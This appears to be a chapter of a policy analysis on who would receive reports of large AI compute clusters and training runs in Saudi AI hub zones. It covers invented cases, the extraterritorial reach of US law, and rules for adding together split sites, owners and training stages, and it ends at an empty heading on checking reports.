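The five cases below are hypothetical and set in Saudi Arabia, as if the draft Global AI Hub Law were in force. Each cluster has 120,000 H100s in one building, connected by 400 Gbit/s links. Its capacity is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, above the US threshold on any reading of the 2023 and 2024 texts. Each cluster trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 49 days at 40% utilisation.

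Each case has two answers. The first assumes that the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal had become final as written and the 2023 order's clause on American cloud providers was in effect. The second applies the law in force in December 2026.

#### An American company's branch in an extended hub

Larkfield, a Delaware company, operates an extended hub through its Riyadh branch. The United States is the guest state. Larkfield owns the chips, trains the model itself and plans to sell it in America and Europe.

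Under the 2024 proposal, Larkfield would have reported both the cluster and the run to the Commerce Department, because the proposal's definition of a covered U.S. person includes foreign branches. The United States would have received the reports because Larkfield is American, not because the United States is the guest state. If India had been the guest state instead, Commerce would still have received them, and India would have received nothing unless it had its own rule.

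In December 2026, Larkfield does not owe anyone a standing report on the cluster. It must notify the European Commission of the model because it plans to sell the model in the EU and the training run is far above 10^25 FLOP. California's law also applies to Larkfield but does not require it to give notice of a training run.

#### The same company's Saudi subsidiary

Larkfield Arabia, incorporated in Saudi Arabia, buys and operates the same cluster in the same hub. Its own staff in Riyadh train the model, and Larkfield sells it under its own name.

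Neither company would probably have owed a report under the 2024 proposal. This is an inference from the definition, which names foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. American law governs the hub, but that does not change the result. Larkfield could therefore have avoided both reports by incorporating its Riyadh office as a subsidiary, without changing the chips or moving them to another building.

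Saudi Arabia has the strongest claim to a report here, since the company is Saudi and the site is on Saudi land, but no known Saudi rule requires one. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists many new Saudi policies and drafts on AI, including a national risk management framework and cybersecurity guidelines. None of their titles suggests a duty to report computing capacity, though a title is weak evidence of what a policy requires.

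Using a subsidiary makes no difference under the EU rule. Larkfield sells the model in Europe under its own name, so it must still notify the Commission.

#### A guest government's own cluster in a private hub

India's government owns and operates a cluster in a private hub, where its engineers train a model for use inside Indian ministries.

The 2024 proposal would not have covered India, because its definition of a covered U.S. person does not include foreign governments. In December 2026 there is still no report. Under the EU's AI Act, the "providers" that may have to submit a notice include public authorities, but this model never reaches the European market.

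Without a report, India would still know about its own cluster, but Saudi Arabia might know only what the bilateral agreement entitles it to know and how much power the hub draws.

The answer could change if India hired an American contractor to run the cluster. The contractor might have "come into possession" of it under the 2024 proposal, and would then have had to report another government's computing power to Commerce.

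#### A virtual hub rented by a French developer

An approved Saudi provider owns and operates a cluster in a virtual hub. A French developer rents the whole cluster to train a model that it plans to sell in the EU. Saudi Arabia has approved France as the state whose law governs the developer's content.

Neither company is a covered U.S. person, so the 2024 proposal would not have applied. If the Saudi provider had been reselling an American company's cloud service, the order's cloud clause would have required the American company to report the French developer's run to Commerce.

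In December 2026, the developer must notify the European Commission. France receives nothing, although French law governs the content. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expects that EU laws such as the AI Act could apply in a Saudi hub "without any complex implementation procedure". But the hub makes little difference to this notice, because the developer would have to notify the Commission even if it trained the model in Texas.

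France could still obtain the records of the run. Under the Saudi draft, as O'Connell describes it, French courts and authorities could order production of the developer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. But France would first have to know that a run worth investigating had taken place.

The result would be different for a Chinese customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November 2026, narrows that position. It requires a US licence when a data centre uses advanced chips to provide significant computing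 power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. About 760 H100s reach it, and their combined capacity is less than 1% of the 2023 US capacity threshold. If a Chinese developer wanted to rent the Saudi cluster, the provider would need a licence, and the US government would learn about the arrangement from the application. France and Saudi Arabia have no comparable source of information about the French developer's run.

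#### An operator from a state with no reporting law

Norland is an invented state with no reporting law. A Norland company operates an extended hub under Norland law, trains its own model there and offers it only in Norland.

Nobody would have received a report on the cluster or the run under the 2024 proposal, and nobody receives one in December 2026. If the company began selling the model in France, it would have to notify the European Commission. If the company had instead rented the cluster to Larkfield, Commerce would have received a report of Larkfield's run under the 2024 proposal.

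#### Results

In the table, "text" means the wording of a rule or proposal settles the answer. "Inference" means the wording leaves room for argument. "No known rule" means no published duty appears to exist, which is less certain than if a text ruled one out. The columns for the 2024 proposal cover only US rules.

| Invented case | Facility report, 2024 proposal | Training-run report, 2024 proposal | Facility report, December 2026 | Training-run report, December 2026 |
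|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company's branch, extended hub | Commerce Department (text) | Commerce Department (text) | Nobody (no known rule) | European Commission (text) |
| Its Saudi subsidiary, extended hub | Probably nobody (inference) | Probably nobody, unless the parent conducts the run (inference) | Nobody (no known rule) | European Commission, from the parent (text) |
| Indian government's cluster, private hub | Nobody (text) | Nobody (text) | Nobody (no known rule) | Nobody (no known rule) |
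| Saudi provider and French developer, virtual hub | Nobody (text) | Nobody, unless the provider resells an American cloud (text) | Nobody (no known rule) | European Commission (text) |
| Norland operator, extended hub | Nobody (text) | Nobody (text) | Nobody (no known rule) | Nobody, unless the model enters the EU market (text) |

Saudi Arabia is the host in all five cases and never receives a report. The United States is the only guest state that would have received one, from the branch. In December 2026 every report goes to the European Commission, which is neither guest nor host. The Commission learns the estimated compute of the run, but the company does not have to say that the cluster is in Saudi Arabia.

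The US government would know something about all five clusters from its export licences. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, including group D:4, to which Saudi Arabia belongs, so sending the H100s there would have required a licence. A licence application covers the planned sale and use of chips, so the government would not learn from it that a cluster is running or that a developer has started a large run.

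### American law and clusters abroad

The 2024 proposal clearly covers Larkfield's branch, but a regulation can go no further than the statute that authorizes it. The presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States, which would probably have limited the reach of Senator Romney's bill, therefore matters for the proposal too.

The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991). Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, accused Aramco, then a Delaware company, of discriminating against him at work in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Court decided that federal employment discrimination law did not apply there, although employer and employee were both American. Later that year, Congress extended the law to American citizens who work abroad for American companies, or for foreign companies that American companies control.

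Courts now follow the Supreme Court's method from *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). They first look for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If they find none, they identify the conduct the statute is mainly about and ask whether it took place in the United States.

The Defense Production Act's power to obtain information from "any person" is probably not a clear enough sign that Congress meant the power to apply abroad, since the Court held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that words like "any" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The bureau's phrase "including foreign branches" would not solve the problem, because it shows the bureau's intent rather than Congress's.

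The government would have a better argument about conduct, because this part of the Act is about supplying information, and Larkfield's head office in California can email a report to Commerce wherever its chips are. A court would probably accept this argument and require Larkfield to report its branch's cluster. This is an inference, as no court appears to have decided how the Act applies to a cluster abroad. The argument is much weaker for Larkfield Arabia, whose staff and records are all in Riyadh.

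The presumption also matters for the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute apply abroad. A zone developer that sold access to Americans would still be fairly easy to cover, because the sales would take place in the United States. A developer with no American customers could probably rely on the presumption, even if it traded with American suppliers.

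Export controls largely avoid this problem. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly covers transfers of controlled goods by both foreign and American persons, so Commerce can require a Saudi provider to obtain a licence for chips already in Riyadh.

Commerce also avoided the gap between branches and subsidiaries in its November 2026 export rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips for any company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". A Malaysian subsidiary of Larkfield would qualify just as a branch would. Morrison Foerster says the duty to report falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, so Larkfield might not have to file anything. Still, the exemption shows that the bureau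 could have covered subsidiaries in 2024 by adding a few words.

### When a parent "acquires" or "comes into possession"

The 2024 proposal might have required Larkfield to report its subsidiary's cluster for a different reason. It covered American companies "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. The proposal did not define these terms, so what follows is inference.

Owning all the shares in Larkfield Arabia would not by itself mean that Larkfield had acquired the subsidiary's cluster. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a parent does not own its subsidiary's property merely because it owns the subsidiary.

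Larkfield would be in a weaker position if it signed the purchase contract itself and then passed the chips to its subsidiary. It could still argue that it had acquired only hardware, which becomes a cluster when someone connects it. But the proposal also covered "developing" a cluster. If Larkfield's engineers in California designed the network and supervised its construction, Larkfield was probably developing the cluster, whoever owned the chips. The duty also applied to activities planned for the next six months, so Larkfield might have had to report before the first server arrived.

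"Coming into possession" is the hardest phrase to interpret. American law often treats people as possessing something they have the power to control, even if someone else is holding it. Suppose Larkfield's staff in California have administrator access to the machines, decide which jobs run on them and can shut out the subsidiary's employees. Larkfield then has a good deal of practical control, and Commerce could reasonably say that Larkfield possesses the cluster.

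*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, suggests when a court might find that a parent company possesses its subsidiary's cluster. The Supreme Court held that a parent was not responsible for the plant just because it controlled the subsidiary that owned it, but could be responsible if it ran the plant itself. The Court also presumed that people who were officers of both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they managed its plant. On this reasoning, Larkfield could appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and receive its profits without possessing the cluster. It would come much closer to possessing it if people who worked only for Larkfield ran the machines from day to day.

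Renting raises a similar question. If Larkfield rented the whole Norland cluster for 49 days, it would control what the chips did, while the Norland company kept the building, the power supply and the right to take the machines back. The bureau's 2009 view that providing cloud capacity is outside the export rules gives Larkfield some support, because it distinguishes using a computer from receiving one. But that view concerned a different law, and the bureau has now narrowed it. A court could rule either way on a tenant with exclusive control.

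The words "coming into" create another gap because they suggest an event, such as a purchase or a handover. A company that already held a large cluster when the rule took effect could argue that it was not acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. The 2023 order covered any company that "possessed" a cluster, and the bureau repeats that word in its Federal Register notice when describing the rule's purpose. The gap was therefore probably poor drafting rather than a deliberate exemption.

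Commerce could also learn about subsidiaries through the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to require reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The Act remains in force in December 2026, so officials could still send Larkfield a survey about its subsidiaries' clusters, and Larkfield would probably have to tell them what it knew. Deliberately refusing to answer can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But, as with the survey of January 2024, officials would have to know whom to ask, and they could not inspect the Riyadh site without Saudi Arabia's consent.

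### When nobody receives a report

Sometimes each government assumes that the other has the information. Suppose the 2024 proposal is in force and a Saudi official looks up Larkfield Arabia's hub in the register of hubs, which lists the United States as the guest state. Al Tamimi & Company reads the draft law as making guest states responsible for their operators' compliance, so the official could reasonably suppose that Washington is counting the chips. An American official, meanwhile, sees a Saudi company with a cluster on Saudi land and supposes that Riyadh is counting them. Neither government has a report, even though both officials have understood the arrangement correctly.

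The absence of a report would not alert them, because the 2024 proposal required a company to confirm that it had nothing to report only after it had filed at least one notice. A company that was ignoring the rule would have filed nothing, just like a company the rule didn't cover.

In other cases neither state has a rule, as with the Norland operator. This is a more serious problem than officials assuming too much, a mistake that one letter to the other government can reveal. Here one of the two governments has to make a rule, and a guest state may not want to.

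Some operators might choose a guest state for this reason. Shipowners often register ships in countries where they have no other business, partly because the rules there are lighter. A company planning a large cluster could likewise set up a subsidiary in Norland and ask to operate under Norland law. Saudi Arabia could prevent this in an extended hub, because it must sign agreements with both the guest state and the operator. It would have less reason to object if it were competing with other hosts for the investment.

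### When two governments receive a report

None of the five cases leads to two reports on the same cluster, because Saudi Arabia has no known reporting rule. If it adopted one while the 2024 proposal was in force, Larkfield's branch would report its 120,000 H100s to both governments. Anyone who added the two national totals would count those chips twice, as 240,000.

The duplicate might be hard to spot. If Saudi Arabia measured capacity at 8-bit precision and the United States at 16-bit, one report would give 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the other 1.2 × 10^20. An analyst could easily think the reports described two different clusters.

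Training runs raise the same difficulty. Suppose that both the 2024 proposal and the EU's AI Act apply to Larkfield, and that it spends another 4 × 10^25 FLOP generating private synthetic data for the model. It could correctly report 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP to Commerce, which counts only the compute used to learn from data, and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to the European Commission, which also counts the compute used to generate the synthetic data.

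Even one government can count a cluster twice. If an American operator rented its cluster to an American developer that gained full control of it, both might file under the 2024 proposal, the operator because it acquired the cluster and the developer because it came into possession of it.

Double counting is a smaller problem than missing reports. An analyst can remove a duplicate if both reports give the site's address, the number of chips and the precision, but cannot count a cluster that nobody reported. However, officials can only find duplicates held by two governments by comparing the reports, which confidentiality rules may prevent. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule binds the US government but not the company. Larkfield could therefore send identical reports to Washington and Riyadh, but Commerce could not routinely confirm to Saudi officials that the two matched.

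A company faces a harder conflict when one state requires it to disclose what another forbids it to disclose. The American contractor that runs India's cluster could face this. India would probably treat the cluster's capacity as secret and forbid the contractor to disclose it, while the 2024 proposal might have required the contractor to report it to Commerce. Indian secrecy law would not necessarily excuse the contractor from reporting. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts could, after weighing the interests on each side, order a French company to hand over evidence even though a French law forbade it. That case concerned a private lawsuit, so applying it to a government survey is an inference. The contractor would be safest asking both governments for a waiver before taking the job, and India would be safest hiring a company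 from a state without a reporting rule.

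## Splitting capacity between a zone and domestic sites

Suppose Larkfield, the invented American company, splits its chips between two sites joined by a fibre link. It installs 80,000 H100s in Virginia and another 80,000 in an extended hub in Saudi Arabia, which it operates through its Riyadh branch. Each site has a capacity of 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, below the US threshold of 10^20, but together they have 1.58 × 10^20. Whether Larkfield must report them depends on the aggregation rule, the part of a reporting rule that determines which sites, companies or stages of training count together.

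At 8-bit precision each site would exceed the threshold by itself, so the rest of the example uses 16-bit.

A split is poor evidence that a company wants to avoid a report, because companies often spread their capacity for ordinary reasons, above all electricity. If Larkfield's sites use as much power per unit of computing capacity as the New Carlisle site, each needs about 126 megawatts, and a single site with all the chips would need about 251. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts because they can more easily replace a customer that goes bankrupt.

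### The two sites under the American texts

The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre. Neither of Larkfield's sites reaches the threshold alone, so Larkfield would have had no cluster to report.

The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition but required "data center networking" of over 300 Gbit/s. Larkfield has one cluster above the threshold if the fibre between Virginia and Riyadh is data centre networking, and two clusters below it otherwise. The phrase usually refers to the network inside a data centre, which favours Larkfield. But removing the single-site condition would have had little effect if links between sites never counted, which favours the Commerce Department.

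Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two large AI data centres, both called Fairwater, that the company has joined by dedicated fibre. Microsoft calls the link an "AI Wide Area Network", and an operator could use that name to argue that such a link is not data centre networking. Commerce could reply by quoting a Microsoft manager, Alistair Speirs, who describes the arrangement as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

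The training threshold avoids this argument. At 40% utilisation, one run across Larkfield's two sites passes 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. The proposal's definition of a training run, as printed in the Federal Register, does not mention buildings or cables, so Larkfield would have had to report the run however it had linked the sites. That duty applies only if one covered person conducts the whole run. A 15-day run would take about 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the threshold, and a company that used the same chips only to serve finished models would have no training run to report.

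A zone can also divide a single building. Suppose all 160,000 chips are in one Riyadh data centre, half in the hub and half under ordinary Saudi law. The order's wording would count them all, because it refers to a physical place. A Saudi rule that stopped at the hub's boundary would count only half. A rule-maker who wants to count the whole building should define a site by its location rather than by the law that applies there.

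### Can distant sites train one model?

An aggregation rule that adds distant sites together makes most sense if those sites can work on one model. The usual way to do this is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. From its share, each site calculates a gradient, which is a list of the small adjustments to each parameter that would improve the model. In synchronous training, the sites exchange and average their gradients after every step and all make the same adjustment, which keeps their copies identical but means that a slow link makes every site wait.

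Epoch AI calculated what it would take to split a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Latency would be a small obstacle, because a signal would travel the length of the network in 24 milliseconds and each training step would take about five seconds. Bandwidth would be harder to provide. Exchanging gradients for a model with 72 trillion parameters in less than a quarter of a second would require each link to carry 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

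On land, that is affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and that the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. These figures come from a calculation, but NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

An overseas zone is harder to connect. Suppose Larkfield trains a one-trillion-parameter model over an 11,000-kilometre fibre route to Riyadh, with the same five-second steps and quarter-second exchanges. A round trip takes about 110 milliseconds, which leaves 140 milliseconds to send 16 trillion bits each way, at 16 bits per parameter. This needs a link of about 114 terabits per second, more than half of MAREA's capacity. At 10 terabits per second, each exchange would take about 1.7 seconds, and the run would take about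 a third longer if the chips stood idle during exchanges.

#### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication methods reduce how much data the sites must exchange. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its parameters. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends the result back to every site. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as in synchronous training.

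Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. But if one site falls behind, the others still have to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this wait. A central synchroniser combines the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

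The researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, using chips divided into eight independent groups. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on vision tests, against 70.1% and 58.7% for a model trained in the standard way. The method also matched standard training for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, 88% of the available computing time was productive with the new method, compared with 58% for standard training that could continue on fewer chips when some failed.

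Google has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a separate simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

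All these speeds are below the 300 Gbit/s minimum in the 2024 proposal, so a rule with that minimum would not count the four regions as one cluster even if it covered long-distance links. Larger models need faster links. Reducing Larkfield's 114 Tbit/s a hundredfold still leaves about 1.1 Tbit/s, which is above the minimum. A rule with a minimum link speed might therefore cover the largest models today but miss them after the next improvement in training methods.

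#### How far the evidence goes

The published tests of low-communication training are far smaller than the runs that reporting rules are meant to cover. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/3,300 of the US training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models with more than 100 billion parameters, but parameter count alone does not show how well a method would work in a run that large.

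It is also uncertain how much quality a long run would lose. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over a long-distance fibre link. Rounding each value to 5 bits instead of 16 let the link carry three times as many updates. Missing 2% of the exchanges increased the model's error by about 0.8%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. With one way of sending the updates, however, small errors built up, and the penalty grew from 0.8% after 40 exchanges to 28.6% after 640. Sending the sites an exact copy of the model every ten exchanges reduced it to about 0.9%. These results come from a model with only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy says that nobody has yet measured how accurate the updates must be late in a language model's training.

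Another doubt concerns the later stages of training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies had compared models straight after pre-training, and that the models' performance after fine-tuning "remains underexplored". Douillard, Rush and colleagues have since found that their method does not hinder these later stages.

The evidence for synchronous training across sites is stronger, because leading developers already do it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, though the companies have not published the distances. According to Epoch AI, Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for its AI network, and says it builds sites far apart because land and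 power are in short supply.

A single site is still simpler to run, because links between sites need extra engineering and can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power. xAI, for example, trained Grok 3 at one location. Larkfield's two sites, at 40% utilisation, would have taken about 91 days to complete Grok 4's training run, the largest publicly known. Two sites of this size are therefore large enough to matter to a rule-maker, who should assume that a company can use them together if it has a good enough reason.

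Kryś and colleagues distinguish this kind of training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which many volunteers contribute chips without a central coordinator. Startups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, Epoch AI finds that such runs are growing about twentyfold a year but thinks their developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. So for now, the drafters of a reporting rule can usually assume that one company planned the run and knows its size.

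### Different owners

Suppose Larkfield Arabia, the Saudi subsidiary, owns the chips in the hub. Even if the fibre counts as data centre networking, the linked cluster now has two owners. Larkfield can say it possesses only the half in Virginia, which is below the threshold, and the subsidiary is probably not a covered person. Two unrelated American companies that linked their sites could similarly argue that each holds only half a cluster. The 2024 proposal has no provision for shared clusters. A rule could cover both situations by requiring anyone who holds part of a linked cluster to report the capacity of the whole.

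The training threshold handles divided ownership better, as long as no company can count only its own share of a run. The Virginian and Saudi sites exchange updates throughout and produce one model, so it is hard to see their work as two separate runs. Larkfield might still say that it conducted the Virginian half and its subsidiary conducted the Saudi half. The rule could settle this by attributing the whole run to every company that helps conduct it.

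If Larkfield rented the two sites from different cloud providers, each provider would see only half of a 10^26 FLOP run. Under the 2023 order's cloud clause, two providers serving a foreign developer this way might each have had nothing to report. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among providers to avoid oversight, and they note that providers would have to share information to notice it. The developer already knows the total, which is a strong reason to make the developer responsible for reporting the run and to use the providers' records as a check.

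### Different dates

Operators often build large sites in stages. Suppose Larkfield installs 80,000 chips in one building in Virginia in March and another 80,000 there in September. Under the 2023 order, which covered possession, Larkfield would have had to report in September.

The 2024 proposal covered acquiring or developing a cluster, so Larkfield could argue that it acquired half a cluster twice. Commerce could answer that adding chips to a cluster counts as developing it, which seems the better reading. Larkfield might still disagree, but the rule-maker can avoid the dispute by asking for the total capacity installed on each reporting date.

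A total for each reporting date would also help when a company links two existing sites. If Larkfield connects Virginia and Riyadh a year after filling both with chips, it buys no chips when the link opens. Under the 2024 wording, the link would count only if connecting the sites was a way of "developing" a cluster. A rule based on what the company has, and what it has connected, on a given date applies in the same way whether the chips or the link came last.

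### Different stages of training

Larkfield might instead use each site for a different stage. Suppose it pre-trains a model in Virginia with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 26 days, and then moves it to Riyadh for reinforcement learning with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 22 days. Training uses 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither site performs 10^26. The sites don't need a fast link, because Larkfield moves the model only once.

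The 2023 order, Senator Romney's bill and the EU's AI Act would all count the two stages together. Under the 2024 proposal, Larkfield could call them separate runs.

This is an ordinary way to divide the work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of jobs, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, that the company's network can allocate among linked sites. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered hardware, because chips can generate the model's attempts at a task without constantly exchanging gradients. The stages after pre-training can also be large. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI scaled up these stages of GPT-5's training as far as it could on a smaller model, instead of pre-training a larger one.

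When training is split by stage, different companies can carry out the stages. If Larkfield Arabia's own staff carry out the reinforcement learning, Larkfield has conducted only the first 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rule that adds together one company's runs would miss the rest. Counting all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it, would close this gap as long as a company with a duty to report develops or sells the model.

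### Choosing what to add together

A rule-maker can add up capacity by site, network or corporate group, and training compute by run or by finished model. The table applies each approach to Larkfield's 160,000 chips.

| What the rule adds together | Larkfield's two sites | What it can miss | What it may include unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | Not counted together | Training across sites | Unconnected servers in one building |
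| Chips on one network | Counted if the link qualifies | Links that are too slow to qualify | Sites that are connected but never train together |
| Chips in one corporate group | Counted together | Unrelated owners; rented chips | Scattered chips that only serve customers |
| Compute in one training run | Counted together if the sites share a run | Unused capacity; stages treated as separate runs | Large but harmless runs |
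| Compute behind one finished model | Counted together across all stages | Unused capacity; abandoned models | Small changes to another developer's large model |

#### Site

Adding up the chips at each site takes little effort, and an outsider can see where a building begins and ends. But a rule based on sites needs a very low threshold to cover training spread across many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5% of the US capacity threshold. At New Carlisle's ratio, such a site would draw about 8 megawatts. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many sites that never take part in a large run.

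A site rule must also define a campus. The nearby buildings Google used for Gemini 2.5 might count as one data centre or several. A maximum distance between buildings, such as the 10 kilometres Epoch AI usually uses in its counts, would make the answer predictable, though any distance is somewhat arbitrary.

#### Network

A network rule comes closest to the technical idea of a cluster, but applying it requires inspecting the cables, which the operator can change. Lowering the rule's minimum connection speed would include more sites that use low-communication methods, but with no minimum, almost every computer on the internet would belong to one cluster.

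*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. This objection is strong against a rule that tries to regulate every connection, but weaker against one that counts sites together only if their operator has configured or used them to train one model. The operator knows whether it has done so, although an outsider may not.

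#### Corporate group

A group rule adds up all the AI chips that a parent company and the companies it controls hold anywhere. It covers Larkfield's two sites whether or not they are connected, and whether the Riyadh office is a branch or a subsidiary. The group should already know how many chips it owns, so the main work is collecting the figures in one place.

This approach works well while ownership remains concentrated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears about scattered training overstated because only around a dozen companies own the data centres involved. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore learn about most of it from five reports.

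A group total is a poor measure of what the chips can do together. A company with 100 small sites of 1,100 H100s each would exceed the threshold, with about 1.09 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, even if every site only answers customers' questions. If the duty is just to list the sites and their capacity, the company loses little by reporting them. Security may be the larger concern, because one document would show where all the company's chips are.

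Joint ventures need their own provision. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture with 120,000 H100s. If each reports only its share, 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, both may fall below the threshold even though the venture is above it. If each reports the whole venture, the regulator receives the same 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s twice. Reporting the whole is safer, because the companies can name the venture in their reports and the regulator can then remove the duplicate.

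#### Training run and finished model

A rule based on training runs applies wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. It takes little effort to apply, because developers already plan how much compute a run will need. But it provides no information about capacity that is idle or serving customers, and it must define when two stages count as one run.

Counting all the compute behind a finished model avoids the problem of stages, but the total may be uncertain until training ends. To give early warning, the duty to report has to begin when the developer plans to exceed the threshold. Otherwise Larkfield could pre-train its model in Virginia and wait to report until the reinforcement learning in Riyadh was nearly complete. A developer that starts from another organisation's model also needs records of that model's earlier training, which may be hard to obtain.

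This rule can easily cover organizations that contribute very little of a model's training compute. Suppose a university spends 10^22 FLOP adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The university has contributed about 0.005% of the total, yet the adapted model is above the threshold. Requiring a minimum contribution would exclude the university, much as the European Commission's one-third test can exclude companies that modify existing models. The minimum should apply to the combined contribution of all companies in a group, so that a developer and its subsidiary do not each fall below it.

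The best combination is probably to total hardware by group and training by finished model. The group total covers idle chips and unconnected sites, and the model total covers rented chips, separate owners and stages in different places. An abandoned run could still go unreported, so the training rule should also cover any single run that exceeds the threshold, as the 2024 proposal did.

### A comparison with cash deposits

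*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting training runs to "structuring", which is dividing a large sum of cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions in one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. A separate rule makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report.

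A compute rule could both count a group's chips together and ban splitting capacity to avoid a report, but the counting rule is more useful. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day can trigger a report whatever the customer's motive, and a group total would likewise include all of Larkfield's chips regardless of why the company split them. Enforcing a ban would require evidence of purpose, which would be hard to obtain when the company can point to a shortage of electricity. A ban might still help if, for instance, internal messages showed that a company had moved chips into a subsidiary only to stay below the threshold.

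The one-day period does not suit training well. Cash transactions take minutes, while a training run can last months and a company may add another stage later. A compute rule should count operations over the model's whole development instead of resetting the total each day or quarter.

### When each government counts only its own part

A good aggregation rule can still fail if each government applies it only on its own territory. Suppose the United States and Saudi Arabia each require a company to report if its computing capacity in that country totals more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Larkfield has 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in each country, so it follows both rules without reporting to either government, even though its combined capacity of 1.58 × 10^20 FLOP/s exceeds the threshold.

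The United States could solve this for Larkfield by asking the parent company for its worldwide total. This would not help if the parent came from Norland, which has no reporting law. In that case Saudi Arabia, as the host, could set a lower threshold for zones and ask operators above it whether they have linked their chips to others abroad. An operator would reach a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s with about 10,100 H100s. Saudi Arabia would then learn whether a second site existed, but it might need help from the other government to learn how large that site was.

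## Checking a report against export licences, power use and satellite images

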